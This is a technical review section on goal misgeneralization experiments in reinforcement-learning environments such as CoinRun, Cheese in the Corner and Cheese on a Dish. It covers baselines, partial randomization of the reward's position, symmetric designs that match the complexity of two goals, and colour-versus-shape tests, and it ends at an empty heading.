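Moving the coin in 2% of training levels cut goal misgeneralization to about a third of its former rate, and moving it more often reduced it further. In the researchers' usual set of 100,000 training levels, 2% is only 2,000 levels, although the agent would have visited each one repeatedly. The researchers did not test any percentage between zero and 2%, so a smaller percentage may be enough in CoinRun.

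### Coins that the agent hits by accident

An agent running right will touch some coins without aiming for them, so the share of coins it collects means little unless the experimenter knows what share it would collect if it ignored them. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. used invisible-coin baselines to measure this.

A baseline can change how a result should be interpreted. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Without that baseline, 59.13% would look like partial success.

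With so many test levels, chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 3.63 percentage points, but the gap doesn't show that the agent was aiming for coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in view behind it.

Hiding the coin from the trained agent gives a better baseline than a policy that moves at random, because the random policy differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in its response to coins. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because their baselines can differ. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the original experiment, and that one of the original authors confirmed that the two teams had used different baselines.

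Accidental pickups also weaken the evidence from a moved coin, because an agent that hits the coin by accident loses no reward by ignoring it. The agent in *CoinRun* missed about 41% of the moved coins. If the coin moved in only 2% of training levels, this agent would lose at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward. If Langosco and colleagues' agents hit coins about as often, a penalty of less than 1% of the reward was enough to prevent most of the misgeneralization.

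### Widening the region where the reward can appear

Researchers can also let the reward appear anywhere in a limited region around its usual place. Shah and colleagues did this in CoinRun, with ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. Their published videos show that the fixed-coin agent, by contrast, reaches the end of the level without the coin and waits there until time runs out.

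Their generator chose the coin's position in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin could lie 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. They describe this as mild diversity. It is mild only in distance, because these three options put the coin away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels, compared with 2% in the other CoinRun sweep.

An agent in CoinRun can also combine the two goals. It starts at the far left, so the coin is always ahead of it, and an agent that runs right and picks up any coin it comes across will do well wherever the coin is. The result therefore can't show whether the agent abandoned "move right" or added "pick up nearby coins" to it. Placing the coin behind the starting position would distinguish these possibilities.

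A maze forces more of a choice between the cheese and the corner, because the paths to them often divide. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top-right corner and varied the region's side from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

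Mini and colleagues found signs of this in the networks themselves. For each network trained with a region of side 3 to 15, they used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in about 550 mazes. In all 13 networks, the farther the cheese was from the top-right corner in a straight line, the less likely the mouse was to reach it, even after they accounted for the cheese's distance from the decision square. This is only a correlation, and distant cheese may be harder to reach for other reasons, but it suggests that the corner's influence fades slowly.

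One reason may be that a wider region rules out one proxy but leaves another. Suppose the cheese is always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. A mouse that goes to the exact corner and stays there will miss most of the cheese, but one that heads for the top-right region and then looks for cheese will find nearly all of it, with at most a short detour. Whether a level is distinguishing depends on the proxy, so α can be close to 100% for "go to the corner" and close to zero for "go to the top-right region, then find the cheese". An experimenter who widens the region should calculate α for both proxies.

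The mazes varied in size, and a 5×5 region covers the whole of the smallest ones. Training with this region therefore placed the cheese anywhere in the smallest mazes, but only near the corner of large ones.

### Cheese in the Corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often they randomized the cheese's position in an environment they call Cheese in the Corner. The maze is always 13×13, the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. One level generator always puts the cheese in the corner, and another puts it in any open square. Each training run draws a share α of its levels from the second generator and the rest from the first.

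The researchers tested values of α from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. They ran ordinary training, which samples new levels from this fixed mixture, for 200 million steps with eight seeds. They then tested each agent on 256 levels with the cheese in a random place.

Agents continued to misgeneralize until α was about 10%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that the agents were pursuing the wrong goal rather than lacking skill. The agents did well at every α when the cheese was in the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere and they missed it, they still reached the corner often enough to score highly on the proxy goal.

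At α = 1%, the agent still learned to go to the corner despite training on roughly 16,000 levels with randomly placed cheese. This estimate assumes that each of the 256 parallel copies of the environment received a new level every 128 steps, for a total of about 1.6 million levels per run. In CoinRun, about 2,000 levels with moved coins had been enough to prevent most failures. The number of distinguishing levels is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will learn the intended goal.

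In some levels, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. This happens in about 18% of levels with cheese in the corner, which is easy to wall off, and about 7% of levels with cheese anywhere. Even a perfect agent would therefore reach the cheese in only about 93% of the test levels. These unsolvable levels barely change the effective α. When α is nominally 10%, about 11% of the solvable training levels come from the generator that moves the cheese.

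The researchers also made 122 versions of a single maze, each with the cheese in a different square. Agents trained with a higher α reached the cheese in more of these squares, but some still failed when it was in certain squares. An agent can therefore pursue the intended goal when the cheese is in one place and the proxy goal when it is in another, which a single average score would not show.

### Why a wider region helped in one maze but not the other

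Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried widening the region. They limited the moved cheese to the top-left *c*×*c* squares and varied *c*. Unlike in the earlier maze sweep, ordinary training produced agents that did badly on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, whatever the value of *c*.

The difference probably comes from how often the cheese moved. In the earlier sweep, the cheese was placed at random in the wider region in every training level. If a region has 15 open squares, the cheese is outside the exact corner in 14 out of 15 levels, or 93%. In the 2025 experiment, only a share α of levels used the wider region, and the cheese stayed in the corner in the rest. A mouse that always went to the corner could therefore lose reward in at most a share α of its levels, however wide the region was.

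The widest setting supports this explanation. When *c* is 13, the region covers the entire maze, so the experiment is the same as the main one. Ordinary training failed there too, so α must have been too low for any region to help. The two mazes also differed in layout, observations and training settings, so the frequency of moved cheese may not explain the whole difference.

| Sweep | Where the reward could move | How often it moved | Result when the reward was anywhere |
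|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Any reachable place | 0%, 2% or more of levels | Far fewer failures at 2% |
| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | Rightmost 20% | About two thirds of levels | Agent collected coins throughout the level |
| Langosco and colleagues, maze | Top-right region of side 1 to 16 | Most levels, except with the smallest regions | Gradual improvement as the region grew |
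| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, maze | Any open square | 0.001% to 10% of levels | Failures until about 10% |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, maze | Top-left region of side *c* | A share α of levels | Failures at every *c* |

### How much reward the proxy goal gives up

The earlier condition α ≤ ε comes from Theorem 1 in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper, which also gives the damage when distinguishing levels become more common. As before, ε is how far below the best possible average reward training may stop, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. Let β be the new, larger share of distinguishing levels once the agent is in use, and let C be the constant from the definition of a distinguishing level.

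If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{use}})\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{use}})-\beta C.$$

Here Λ^train and Λ^use are the mixtures of levels in training and in use, and V^R is the average reward for the intended goal. The first inequality is the earlier result about training. The second means that the same policy does badly when distinguishing levels become common.

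Take α = 2% and a maze in which the best policy earns 0.99 per level. A mouse that always goes to the corner also earns 0.99 in the 98% of levels with cheese there. Suppose it earns nothing in the other 2%. Its average is

$$0.98\times0.99+0.02\times0=0.9702,$$

which is 0.0198 below the best possible average. If training stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best, it could stop at this policy. If the cheese is then away from the corner in every level, the mouse's average falls from 0.9702 to zero.

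More accurate training rules out the pure corner policy but can still leave a partial version of it. Suppose training comes within ε = 0.01 of the best score, and α = 2% of levels are distinguishing. A mouse that goes to the corner in half of the distinguishing levels, and to the cheese in the rest, loses only 0.0099 on average, which is within that margin. In general, a mouse can go to the corner in up to about ε/α of the distinguishing levels, so with the same ε, the share falls to 10% when α is 10%. This may partly explain why some agents had blind spots.

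The size of the penalty alone does not predict which goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, ignoring the coin probably reduced the reward by less than 1% when α was 2%. Many agents lose more than that by dying on the way, yet training mostly produced policies that collected the coin. In Cheese in the Corner, training at α = 1% produced policies that pursued the proxy goal instead. Something else must have contributed to the difference, such as the complexity gap, the salience of the coin and the cheese, or the training method.

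### Adding evidence does not equalize complexity

Moving the coin makes the proxy less predictive of reward but doesn't change the gap in complexity between the two goals, because only the intended goal requires the agent to detect the coin.

The share α is a setting of the main experiment and isn't used in the calibration runs. If the cheese takes twice as long to learn as the corner in those runs, that ratio stays the same whether the experimenter later chooses an α of 0%, 2% or 50%.

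The effect of randomization can be added to the earlier crude model of how often an agent pursues the proxy. Let p be the share of distinguishing test levels in which it does so, and write

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+k\Delta-mE.$$

As before, Δ is the complexity gap, k is its weight, and b is any remaining preference for the proxy. The new term E is the average reward an agent loses during training by pursuing the proxy, and m is its weight. Moving the coin increases E and leaves Δ unchanged.

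In one invented environment, the goals are badly matched, so kΔ = 3, but the experimenter moves the coin often enough to make mE = 5, and b is zero. In another, the goals match exactly and the coin never moves, but the network itself is biased toward coins, so b = −2. The right-hand side is −2 in both cases, so both agents pursue the proxy in about 12% of test levels. The low rate in the first environment is entirely due to the evidence against the proxy.

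The experimenter therefore has to measure the complexity gap separately. A fall in misgeneralization after randomization does not show that the two goals were matched in complexity. If misgeneralization continues, the network may have a strong preference for simple goals, or the evidence may have been too weak to have an effect.

Randomizing the cheese's position rewards the network for learning to locate the cheese. But most of the levels that do this also penalize going to the corner, so the experimenter can't tell which effect changed the agent's behavior. Avoiding this requires moving both targets together, which is impossible when the proxy is a fixed corner.

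Complete randomization goes too far for a test of preferences. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of about 126 open squares, it will be in the corner in fewer than 1% of levels. A mouse that heads for the corner will find cheese mainly by bumping into it on the way. Going to the corner then no longer earns nearly as much reward as going to the cheese, so an agent that learns to fetch the cheese has shown only that it can follow its reward.

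### Finding rare distinguishing levels

To find the levels that provide the most evidence, regret-based training selects those with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns there. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so this training will show it many such mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared several versions of this approach with ordinary training. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them prevented goal misgeneralization at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. The strongest version, which made altered copies of useful levels and used the best possible score for each one, worked well at every positive α they tested.

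Regret-based training increases the share of distinguishing levels during training, so the agent receives far more evidence against the proxy than it would at the nominal α. This makes the method promising for preventing goal misgeneralization but unsuitable for testing which of two matched goals a network prefers. A preference experiment should instead sample levels from a fixed mixture.

### Using partial randomization as a measurement

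Partial randomization can still measure how much contrary evidence it takes to overcome agents' preference for the proxy at a given complexity gap. The experimenter trains agents at several values of α and finds the lowest value, α\*, at which they stop preferring the proxy. This threshold could be defined as the value at which agents pursue the proxy in half of the distinguishing test levels.

A single threshold is hard to interpret, and thresholds from different games are hard to compare. Varying the complexity gap within one game and measuring α\* each time would be more informative. Lovering and colleagues did something similar with pairs of features in language models.

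For example, an experimenter could make two versions of a maze. In calibration runs, the cheese takes twice as long to learn as the corner in the first version, and equally long in the second. Suppose α\* is 6% in the first version and 0.2% in the second. The preference for the corner then withstood 30 times as much contrary evidence when the cheese was slower to learn, which would suggest that the difference in learning time was helping the proxy. If α\* were 6% in both versions, the preference for the corner would need another explanation.

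The share of moved-cheese levels, α, is only a rough measure of evidence, because an agent heading for the corner sometimes reaches the cheese on the way. To correct for this, the experimenter can run both calibration agents, one trained only on the corner and the other only on the cheese, on the same moved-cheese levels. If the cheese agent earns ℓ more cheese reward on average, an agent pursuing the proxy loses about αℓ per training level. For example, if the cheese agent averages 0.90 and the corner agent 0.15, then ℓ is 0.75, and with α at 4% the loss is about 0.03 per level.

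All runs should use the same number of training steps, since longer training slightly lowered the amount of contrary evidence needed in another of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes. Every version should also include a run with α = 0, which tests the agent's preference without evidence against the proxy. The runs with higher α measure how easily such evidence can overturn that preference.

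## Replacing the fixed direction or corner with a second object

Moving the cheese more often gives the agent evidence against the corner, but the corner remains easier to find than the cheese. Replacing the corner with a second object can remove that difference. If the second object shares a square with the cheese and moves with it from level to level, the agent has to look for a target whichever goal it learns, and the two goals still earn exactly the same reward.

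### Cheese on a Dish

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a maze of this kind called Cheese on a Dish. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, which gives a reward of 1. The proxy goal is to reach a dish, which gives no reward. One level generator puts both objects on the same random open square, and another picks a square for each independently. A training run draws a share α of its levels from the second generator and the rest from the first. The mazes have the same size and density of walls as Cheese in the Corner.

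In Cheese on a Dish, an episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, or after 128 steps, so a mouse that reaches the dish first earns nothing. In Cheese in the Corner, by contrast, a mouse can visit the corner and then fetch the cheese, and a 20-step detour reduces its reward by only about 2%. The dish therefore works like a wall for a mouse that wants the cheese, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat it as one when they calculate the best possible score.

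The network receives each moment of the game as a stack of 15×15 binary grids, or channels. One channel shows the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, while the dish appears in D identical channels. For the main experiments, the researchers deliberately used an unmatched version, with D = 6, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish and so produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. The matched version has D = 1.

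With one channel each, the two goals are equally complex on all five measures. The position of either object carries about 7 bits. In a level where they share a square, the same route leads to both, and a mouse moving at random reaches them at the same moment. Each object is a single lit square in its own channel, so neither needs a more complex detector. Calibration runs would also match, because training on the dish alone is the same as training on the cheese alone with two channels relabelled.

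The design adapts a maze in which Langosco and colleagues made an agent choose between an object of the familiar colour and one of the familiar shape. Separate channels avoid the difficulty of comparing colours with shapes, and they make training faster. On a laptop, the code library *jaxgmg* runs Cheese on a Dish at about 6.9 million steps per second with on-off channels and about 47,000 with colour pictures.

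### Fewer dish channels, less misgeneralization

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran ordinary training for 200 million steps with three seeds at each setting, then tested the agents on 256 levels from the generator that places the objects independently.

With six dish channels, the agents pursued the cheese when α was 1% or more. When α was zero or very small, they scored poorly on the cheese but well on the dish, and they still did well when the two objects shared a square. They had therefore learned the proxy goal while keeping their skill. Their behavior changed between α = 0.1% and 1%.

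Longer training moved this threshold slightly. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At lower values of α, extra training helped less and less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not help as much as 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

The researchers then varied the number of dish channels (D = 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24) and trained agents at α = 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. At 0.03%, only about 470 of the roughly 1.6 million levels in a run come from the second generator. With one channel, ordinary training was "somewhat robust" even when α was small. Adding channels made ordinary training significantly more likely to produce the wrong goal.

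Regret-based training performed about equally well at every D and selected distinguishing levels at about the same rate. The similar selection rate suggests that extra channels make a network more inclined to use the dish when it receives evidence against it, rather than hiding that evidence. In the crude model described earlier, changing D alters the preference for the proxy and leaves the evidence term E roughly unchanged, while changing α does the reverse.

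The corner maze and the dish maze share a codebase, network design and training length, so their thresholds are easier to compare than those of CoinRun and the older mazes.

| Proxy goal | Channels showing the proxy | Where ordinary training began to produce the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | None | α of about 10% |
| Dish | 6 | α between about 0.1% and 1% |
| Dish | 1 | Partly robust at 0.03%, the lowest α tested |

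The agents needed less evidence as the proxy lost its advantages, as would be expected if the complexity gap helps the proxy. But the comparison between the corner and the dish is confounded, because going to the dish ends the episode and rules out any later reward, while a mouse that reaches the corner can still come across the cheese. Each distinguishing level therefore penalizes going to the dish more than going to the corner. The comparison between one dish channel and six avoids this confound because only the observation differs.

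"Somewhat robust" could also be misleading when D = 1. An agent with no preference between the objects would reach the cheese first in about half of the solvable test levels, so it would earn roughly half of the best possible score. This could look like partial success compared with the near-zero score of an agent that always goes to the dish. Only a score clearly above half would show that the agent prefers the cheese.

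The most useful setting for a test of preference is D = 1 with α = 0, where the goals match and training contains no evidence against either. The published sweep over D starts at α = 0.03%, so it omits this setting, but the setting's result can be partly predicted without running it.

### Why one channel each produces a tie

An untrained network's weights can be written as (u, v, w), where u applies to the cheese channel, v applies to the dish channel, and w contains all the other weights. If the program draws u and v from the same distribution, the swapped network (v, u, w) was equally likely.

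Suppose both networks are trained with α = 0, using the same levels and the same random numbers. The cheese and dish channels always show identical pictures, so swapping the weights that read them doesn't change a network's output. The two networks therefore choose the same actions, earn the same rewards and receive the same updates, and after training they still differ only in that these weights are swapped.

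They differ only when the objects separate. If one network goes to the cheese in a given test level, its twin goes to the dish in the level where the two objects have traded places. The test generator produces both levels equally often. Averaged over seeds and test levels,

$$P(\text{reaches cheese first})=P(\text{reaches dish first}).$$

The equation holds for any network size and any length of training. It describes averages, so a particular batch of seeds may still lean one way by chance.

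Brown and Young used similar reasoning to save computing time. Their agents saw colour pictures in which red and blue objects each occupied one colour channel, so training an agent on a blue target in the second stage would have mirrored training it on a red one. They therefore left out the blue targets and trained 96 two-stage agents instead of 144. This reasoning does not extend to shapes, because exchanging a cross for a ring changes the pattern of pixels within the same colour channel, and their agents did respond to some shapes more than others.

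### Checking for hidden differences between the objects

A symmetry argument fails if the environment or the training code treats the objects differently anywhere. Most possible differences are easy to check against the published description of Cheese on a Dish.

- **Number of channels.** The main setting, D = 6, breaks the symmetry on purpose. D = 1 restores it.
- **What happens on contact.** If the cheese ended the episode but the dish did not, a mouse could cross the dish on its way to the cheese but not the other way round. In Cheese on a Dish, either object ends the episode, and each disappears from its channel when the mouse collects it.
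- **Placement.** Both objects can occupy any open square except the mouse's starting square, and the second generator draws their positions independently from the same set. It puts them on the same square by chance in fewer than 1% of its levels.
- **Reward.** Only the cheese gives reward. When α is zero this makes no difference, because the mouse always collects both objects at once. When α is above zero, reward favours the cheese, which is the purpose of the distinguishing levels.
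- **Overlap.** Separate channels show both objects in full when they share a square. In an ordinary picture, one object could cover the other.
- **The network and optimizer.** The code must draw the starting weights for both channels from the same distribution and use the same learning rate for both. A network that has already learned to find cheese in another task would fail this requirement.

With D = 1 and α = 0, the published environment passes every check that concerns the game itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a standard convolutional network and one learning rate throughout, so their training setup gives no obvious reason to expect a difference between the objects either. Swapping the two channels in the code and repeating a run is an easy way to look for bugs. If the experimenter also swaps the channels' starting weights, the new agent should make the same choices as the old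 one with the objects reversed, apart from small rounding errors.

### A tie across seeds can hide very different agents

The symmetry argument does not determine how an individual agent behaves, because different behaviors can satisfy the equation. Half of the seeds might produce agents that always choose the cheese and the other half agents that always choose the dish, or every agent might go to whichever object is nearer.

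The mathematics of the first layer gives some idea of what to expect. When both channels show the same picture x, the layer's response is

$$u * x + v * x = (u+v) * x,$$

where ∗ is the convolution that slides the weights across the picture. Each weight in u therefore receives the same gradient as its counterpart in v. Adam, the optimizer that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, moves both weights by the same amount. If c_t is the total change after t updates, then

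$$u_t=u_0+c_t,\qquad v_t=v_0+c_t,\qquad u_t-v_t=u_0-v_0.$$

The difference between the two sets of weights stays at its random initial value because training never changes it. Later layers may amplify or suppress this difference, but they receive no training signal about which object is which.

If c_t grows much larger than the starting weights, the network will respond to the cheese and the dish almost identically, and the mouse will probably treat them as interchangeable. If c_t stays small, random differences in the starting weights could give each agent a lasting preference for one object. Larger networks and longer training could change which outcome is more likely without making agents favor either object on average across seeds.

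A third outcome is that the agent pursues neither object. In training it sees the cheese and the dish only together, so it could learn to look for a square where both channels are active. When the objects are separated, no such square exists and the agent may wander. This capability failure would lower the scores for both goals equally. An experimenter who records only how often the agent reaches the cheese could mistake the failure for a preference for the dish.

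*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, examines agents in a simple environment that left some goals underspecified. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and it was often hard to explain why they chose one goal over another in a given case. The researchers propose that subtle features of the environment determine the choice. In a maze with two nearly interchangeable objects, those features could include the distance to each object, the layout of the walls or the direction the mouse would have to turn first.

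### Why extra channels favour the dish

A linear model illustrates how copying the dish channel gives the dish an advantage. It is far simpler than the networks in the experiment. Suppose the agent scores every square and walks to the square with the highest score, where

$$\text{score}=a\,x_{\text{cheese}}+\sum_{i=1}^{D} b_i\,x_{\text{dish},i}.$$

Each x is 1 if its object is on the square and 0 otherwise. All the weights start at zero, and training pushes the score of the target square towards 1.

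When the objects share a square, all 1 + D inputs are 1 there. Every weight receives the same gradient, so the weights stay equal as they grow, and training stops changing them when they add up to 1. Each weight is then 1/(1 + D). One of these weights belongs to the cheese and the other D belong to the dish.

| Dish channels, D | Score of the cheese alone | Score of the dish alone |
|---|---|---|
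| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

When the cheese and the dish have one channel each, the cheese holds half of the total weight and the agent has no reason to prefer either object. With six dish channels, the cheese's share falls to one seventh and the agent goes to the dish. Copying the channel makes the dish's position easier to use but adds no information, and the dish predicts the reward no better at D = 6 than at D = 1. A stronger signal had a similar effect in Hermann and colleagues' experiments on availability.

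Part of this result carries over to the real network. In its first layer, the weights for every dish channel gain the same amount c_t as those for the cheese channel, so when the objects separate, the learned part of the layer's response is D times as strong for the dish as for the cheese. The later layers are not linear, so this ratio does not predict how often the mouse will choose the dish. For example, if a later unit activated only when it received at least 70% of the full signal, the dish alone would activate it at D = 6, but neither object alone would at D = 1.

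The model also shows how contrary evidence competes with the extra channels. Suppose that in a share α of levels the objects are apart, and training pushes the score of the cheese towards 1 and the score of the dish towards 0. With squared error, plain gradient descent and a small α, the dish's total weight B quickly rises to about D/(1 + D) and then decays slowly:

$$B(t)\approx\frac{D}{1+D}\,e^{-2\alpha Dt/(1+D)}.$$

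Here t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The cheese overtakes the dish when B falls below one half. At D = 1, B starts at one half, so any positive α puts the cheese ahead almost at once. At D = 6, the cheese overtakes the dish at t ≈ 0.31/α, and at D = 24, at about 0.34/α. Cutting α to a tenth makes both times ten times as long.

Both patterns resemble the experiment, where agents with one dish channel needed very little evidence and agents with six channels at α = 0.1% recovered when training continued. In the linear model, most of the delay comes from the first few extra channels. Comparing when real agents switch from the dish to the cheese at D = 3, 6 and 24 would test whether this is also true of them.

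If calibration runs show that one object takes longer to learn, the experimenter can also copy its channel until the training times match. For a finer adjustment, the experimenter can keep one channel and change the value that marks the object from 1 to k. In the linear model with plain gradient descent, a channel with value k acts like k² copies. Adam rescales the updates to each weight, so with Adam the effect should be closer to k copies. Either change alters how the network learns, so the experimenter has to calibrate again afterward.

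### What an exact tie can be used for

Perfect symmetry guarantees that the two goals are equally complex, but it also determines the test's result in advance. If nothing in training separates the cheese from the dish, only the designers know which is the intended goal, so no systematic preference for the proxy could appear, whatever the network's inductive biases.

The symmetric version is still useful as a control. Suppose an experimenter trains 100 agents with D = 1 and α = 0, and 70 of them usually choose the dish. If each agent were equally likely to favor either object, a result at least that lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 such experiments, so the environment or the code almost certainly contains a hidden difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report about 40 minutes per ordinary training run on one high-end GPU, so training 100 agents would take about 67 GPU-hours. Their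 experiments with different observations took 350 GPU-hours.

Once the control produces a tie, the experimenter can introduce one difference at a time. Adding dish channels tests how strongly a network responds to availability. To test whether networks favour one kind of target for reasons other than difficulty, the experimenter can give the goals different kinds of target, such as an object and a place, and match them by training time. These goals are not symmetric, so the result is not known in advance. Their match is measured rather than proved, so it is only as accurate as the calibration runs.

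### Mirroring CoinRun

CoinRun needs a different repair because its simplest proxy, "move right", is a direction rather than a target. Nobody appears to have published a matched version, so the following design is a proposal.

The experimenter first mirrors half of the training levels, so that the agent starts on the right and the coin lies at the left end. An agent that always moves right gets no reward in those levels, so its reward falls by half. Moving right is therefore no longer a good proxy, even though the coin is still always at the end of the level.

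A simple way to mirror a level is to flip the picture and swap the agent's left and right actions. But if the background or character looks different when flipped, the agent could learn to move right in normal pictures and left in flipped ones. This is the old proxy with an added check for whether the picture is flipped. Generating levels in both directions with the same artwork avoids this problem.

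Mirroring leaves at least two other proxies. The agent can still succeed by going to the wall, because the coin always lies next to the end wall, or by moving away from the start. Starting the agent in the middle of the level, with terrain on both sides, removes the second proxy. Both ends would then have a wall, so the designers would have to make the one beside the coin recognizable, for example by turning it into a tower. An agent heading for the tower and an agent heading for the coin would each need to find a target that could be on either side.

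The tower and the coin are still not matched. A tower is larger than a coin, so the network will probably learn to detect it sooner, and the agent may also see it from farther away. Calibration runs with only the coin or only the tower rewarded would show how much the size difference matters.

Langosco and colleagues found that the policy moved right while the critic assigned high value to the end wall, which hints at what mirrored levels might do. Mirroring makes the policy's proxy useless but leaves the critic's intact. The policy might then learn to seek the wall, or it could learn to seek the coin, since it has to look for something either way.

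A closer match requires an object whose position can vary. The designers could replace the tower with a flag about as large and as visible as the coin, and place the coin and the flag together at a random point on either side of the start. This would be a platform-game version of Cheese on a Dish. Both objects should have the same effect on contact, and neither should block the agent's path or give it a platform to jump from.

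The test levels then need the coin on one side of the agent and the flag on the other, at equal distances and behind obstacles of similar difficulty. If both were on the same side, the agent would run into the nearer one regardless of its goal. This problem affects only some maze levels but nearly all platform-game levels, because the agent in a platform game moves mostly along one line.

The roadmap for *jaxgmg* lists a simplified platform game called "Coin at the end". These changes would be convenient to try in such a game, because its designers could choose the starting position and the channels without altering the original CoinRun code.

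### What the repair gives up

Each of these changes makes CoinRun a less striking example. The original agent ran past a coin it had the skill to collect. An agent that goes to a flag after thousands of levels where the flag and the coin were together has made a less surprising mistake. When α is zero, it is not clear that the agent has made a mistake, because no level gave it a reason to choose the coin over the flag.

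The gap in difficulty may also be worth keeping. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier than the intended goal, and the proxies that cause trouble outside the laboratory may usually be easier too. If so, an environment that equalizes difficulty removes the main cause of the failure it is meant to study, and researchers could not use its results to estimate how often goal misgeneralization will occur in ordinary tasks.

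That objection is right about frequency, but testing whether agents learn proxy goals because those goals are easier still requires an environment where the proxy and intended goals are equally complex. Using the original game alongside the repaired versions keeps the directional proxy and allows a comparison with matched goals.

An experimenter could therefore train agents on a series of four games that share the coin, the obstacles and the network: the original, the mirrored version, one with a tower and one with a flag. For each game, they would find the share of distinguishing levels at which agents begin to prefer the coin, and use the calibration runs to estimate how much reward the proxy loses in each such level. If difficulty drives the preference for the proxy, agents should need less evidence to prefer the coin in each successive game, as the calibration times converge. If agents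 need almost as little evidence in the mirrored game as in the flag game, most of the original effect came from using a proxy that required no target detection, and the remaining differences between the coin and the wall mattered much less.

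## Balancing colour against shape in image observations

Counting channels works only when each object has its own channels. Most agents receive a colour image, in which all objects share the same red, green and blue channels. Two features of a single object, such as its colour and shape, can then lead to rival goals. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" require the same route-finding, so they differ in complexity only because one feature is harder to detect than the other, and no environment setting directly controls that difficulty.

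### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than gems.

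The two objects were not equally visible, which may account for some of the apparent preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 before the network receives it. In the largest mazes, this leaves each maze square two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image erased the line in about half of them and the gem in about 20%.

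Suppose an agent has no preference. It goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses evenly when it can see both or neither. It will reach the gem first in

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.8-0.5)=65\%$$

of levels. The observed 89% is well above that, so visibility probably doesn't explain the whole preference, but 65% is a fairer baseline than 50%.

### One colour channel out of three

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze to remove these differences. It always had 5×5 squares and no dead ends, so the agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours, with each channel fully on or fully off. A training run took about 40 GPU-minutes instead of 40 GPU-hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes.

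They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds, varying only the random seed. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. Even an agent heading straight for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A simple preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because the green line is no more yellow than the red one.

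The explanation lies in how computers encode colour. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by reading either channel and ignoring the other. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

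An agent that reads only the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, the agent sees both objects at equal brightness, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it then goes to the line. The same agent would therefore seem to favour colour in one test and shape in the other. They conclude that the choice of channel is arbitrary, and it can change with the seed even when the training procedure is the same.

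To check whether the textures had made one channel more useful, the researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike, and the agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line. An agent's choice between those two lines also helped predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, with an R² of 0.56, so the choice of channel accounts for a little over half of the variation between agents.

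Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one channel against a black background, and expected no misgeneralization. They then offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, which look equally bright in the red channel. The agents split about evenly between the two, though they would have gone to the line if shape determined their choice whenever brightness was equal. The researchers have no explanation for this result.

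Of 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. An experimenter who trains one agent, or even ten, could easily mistake an effect of the random seed for a property of the network.

### Twelve goals and 276 pairs of objects

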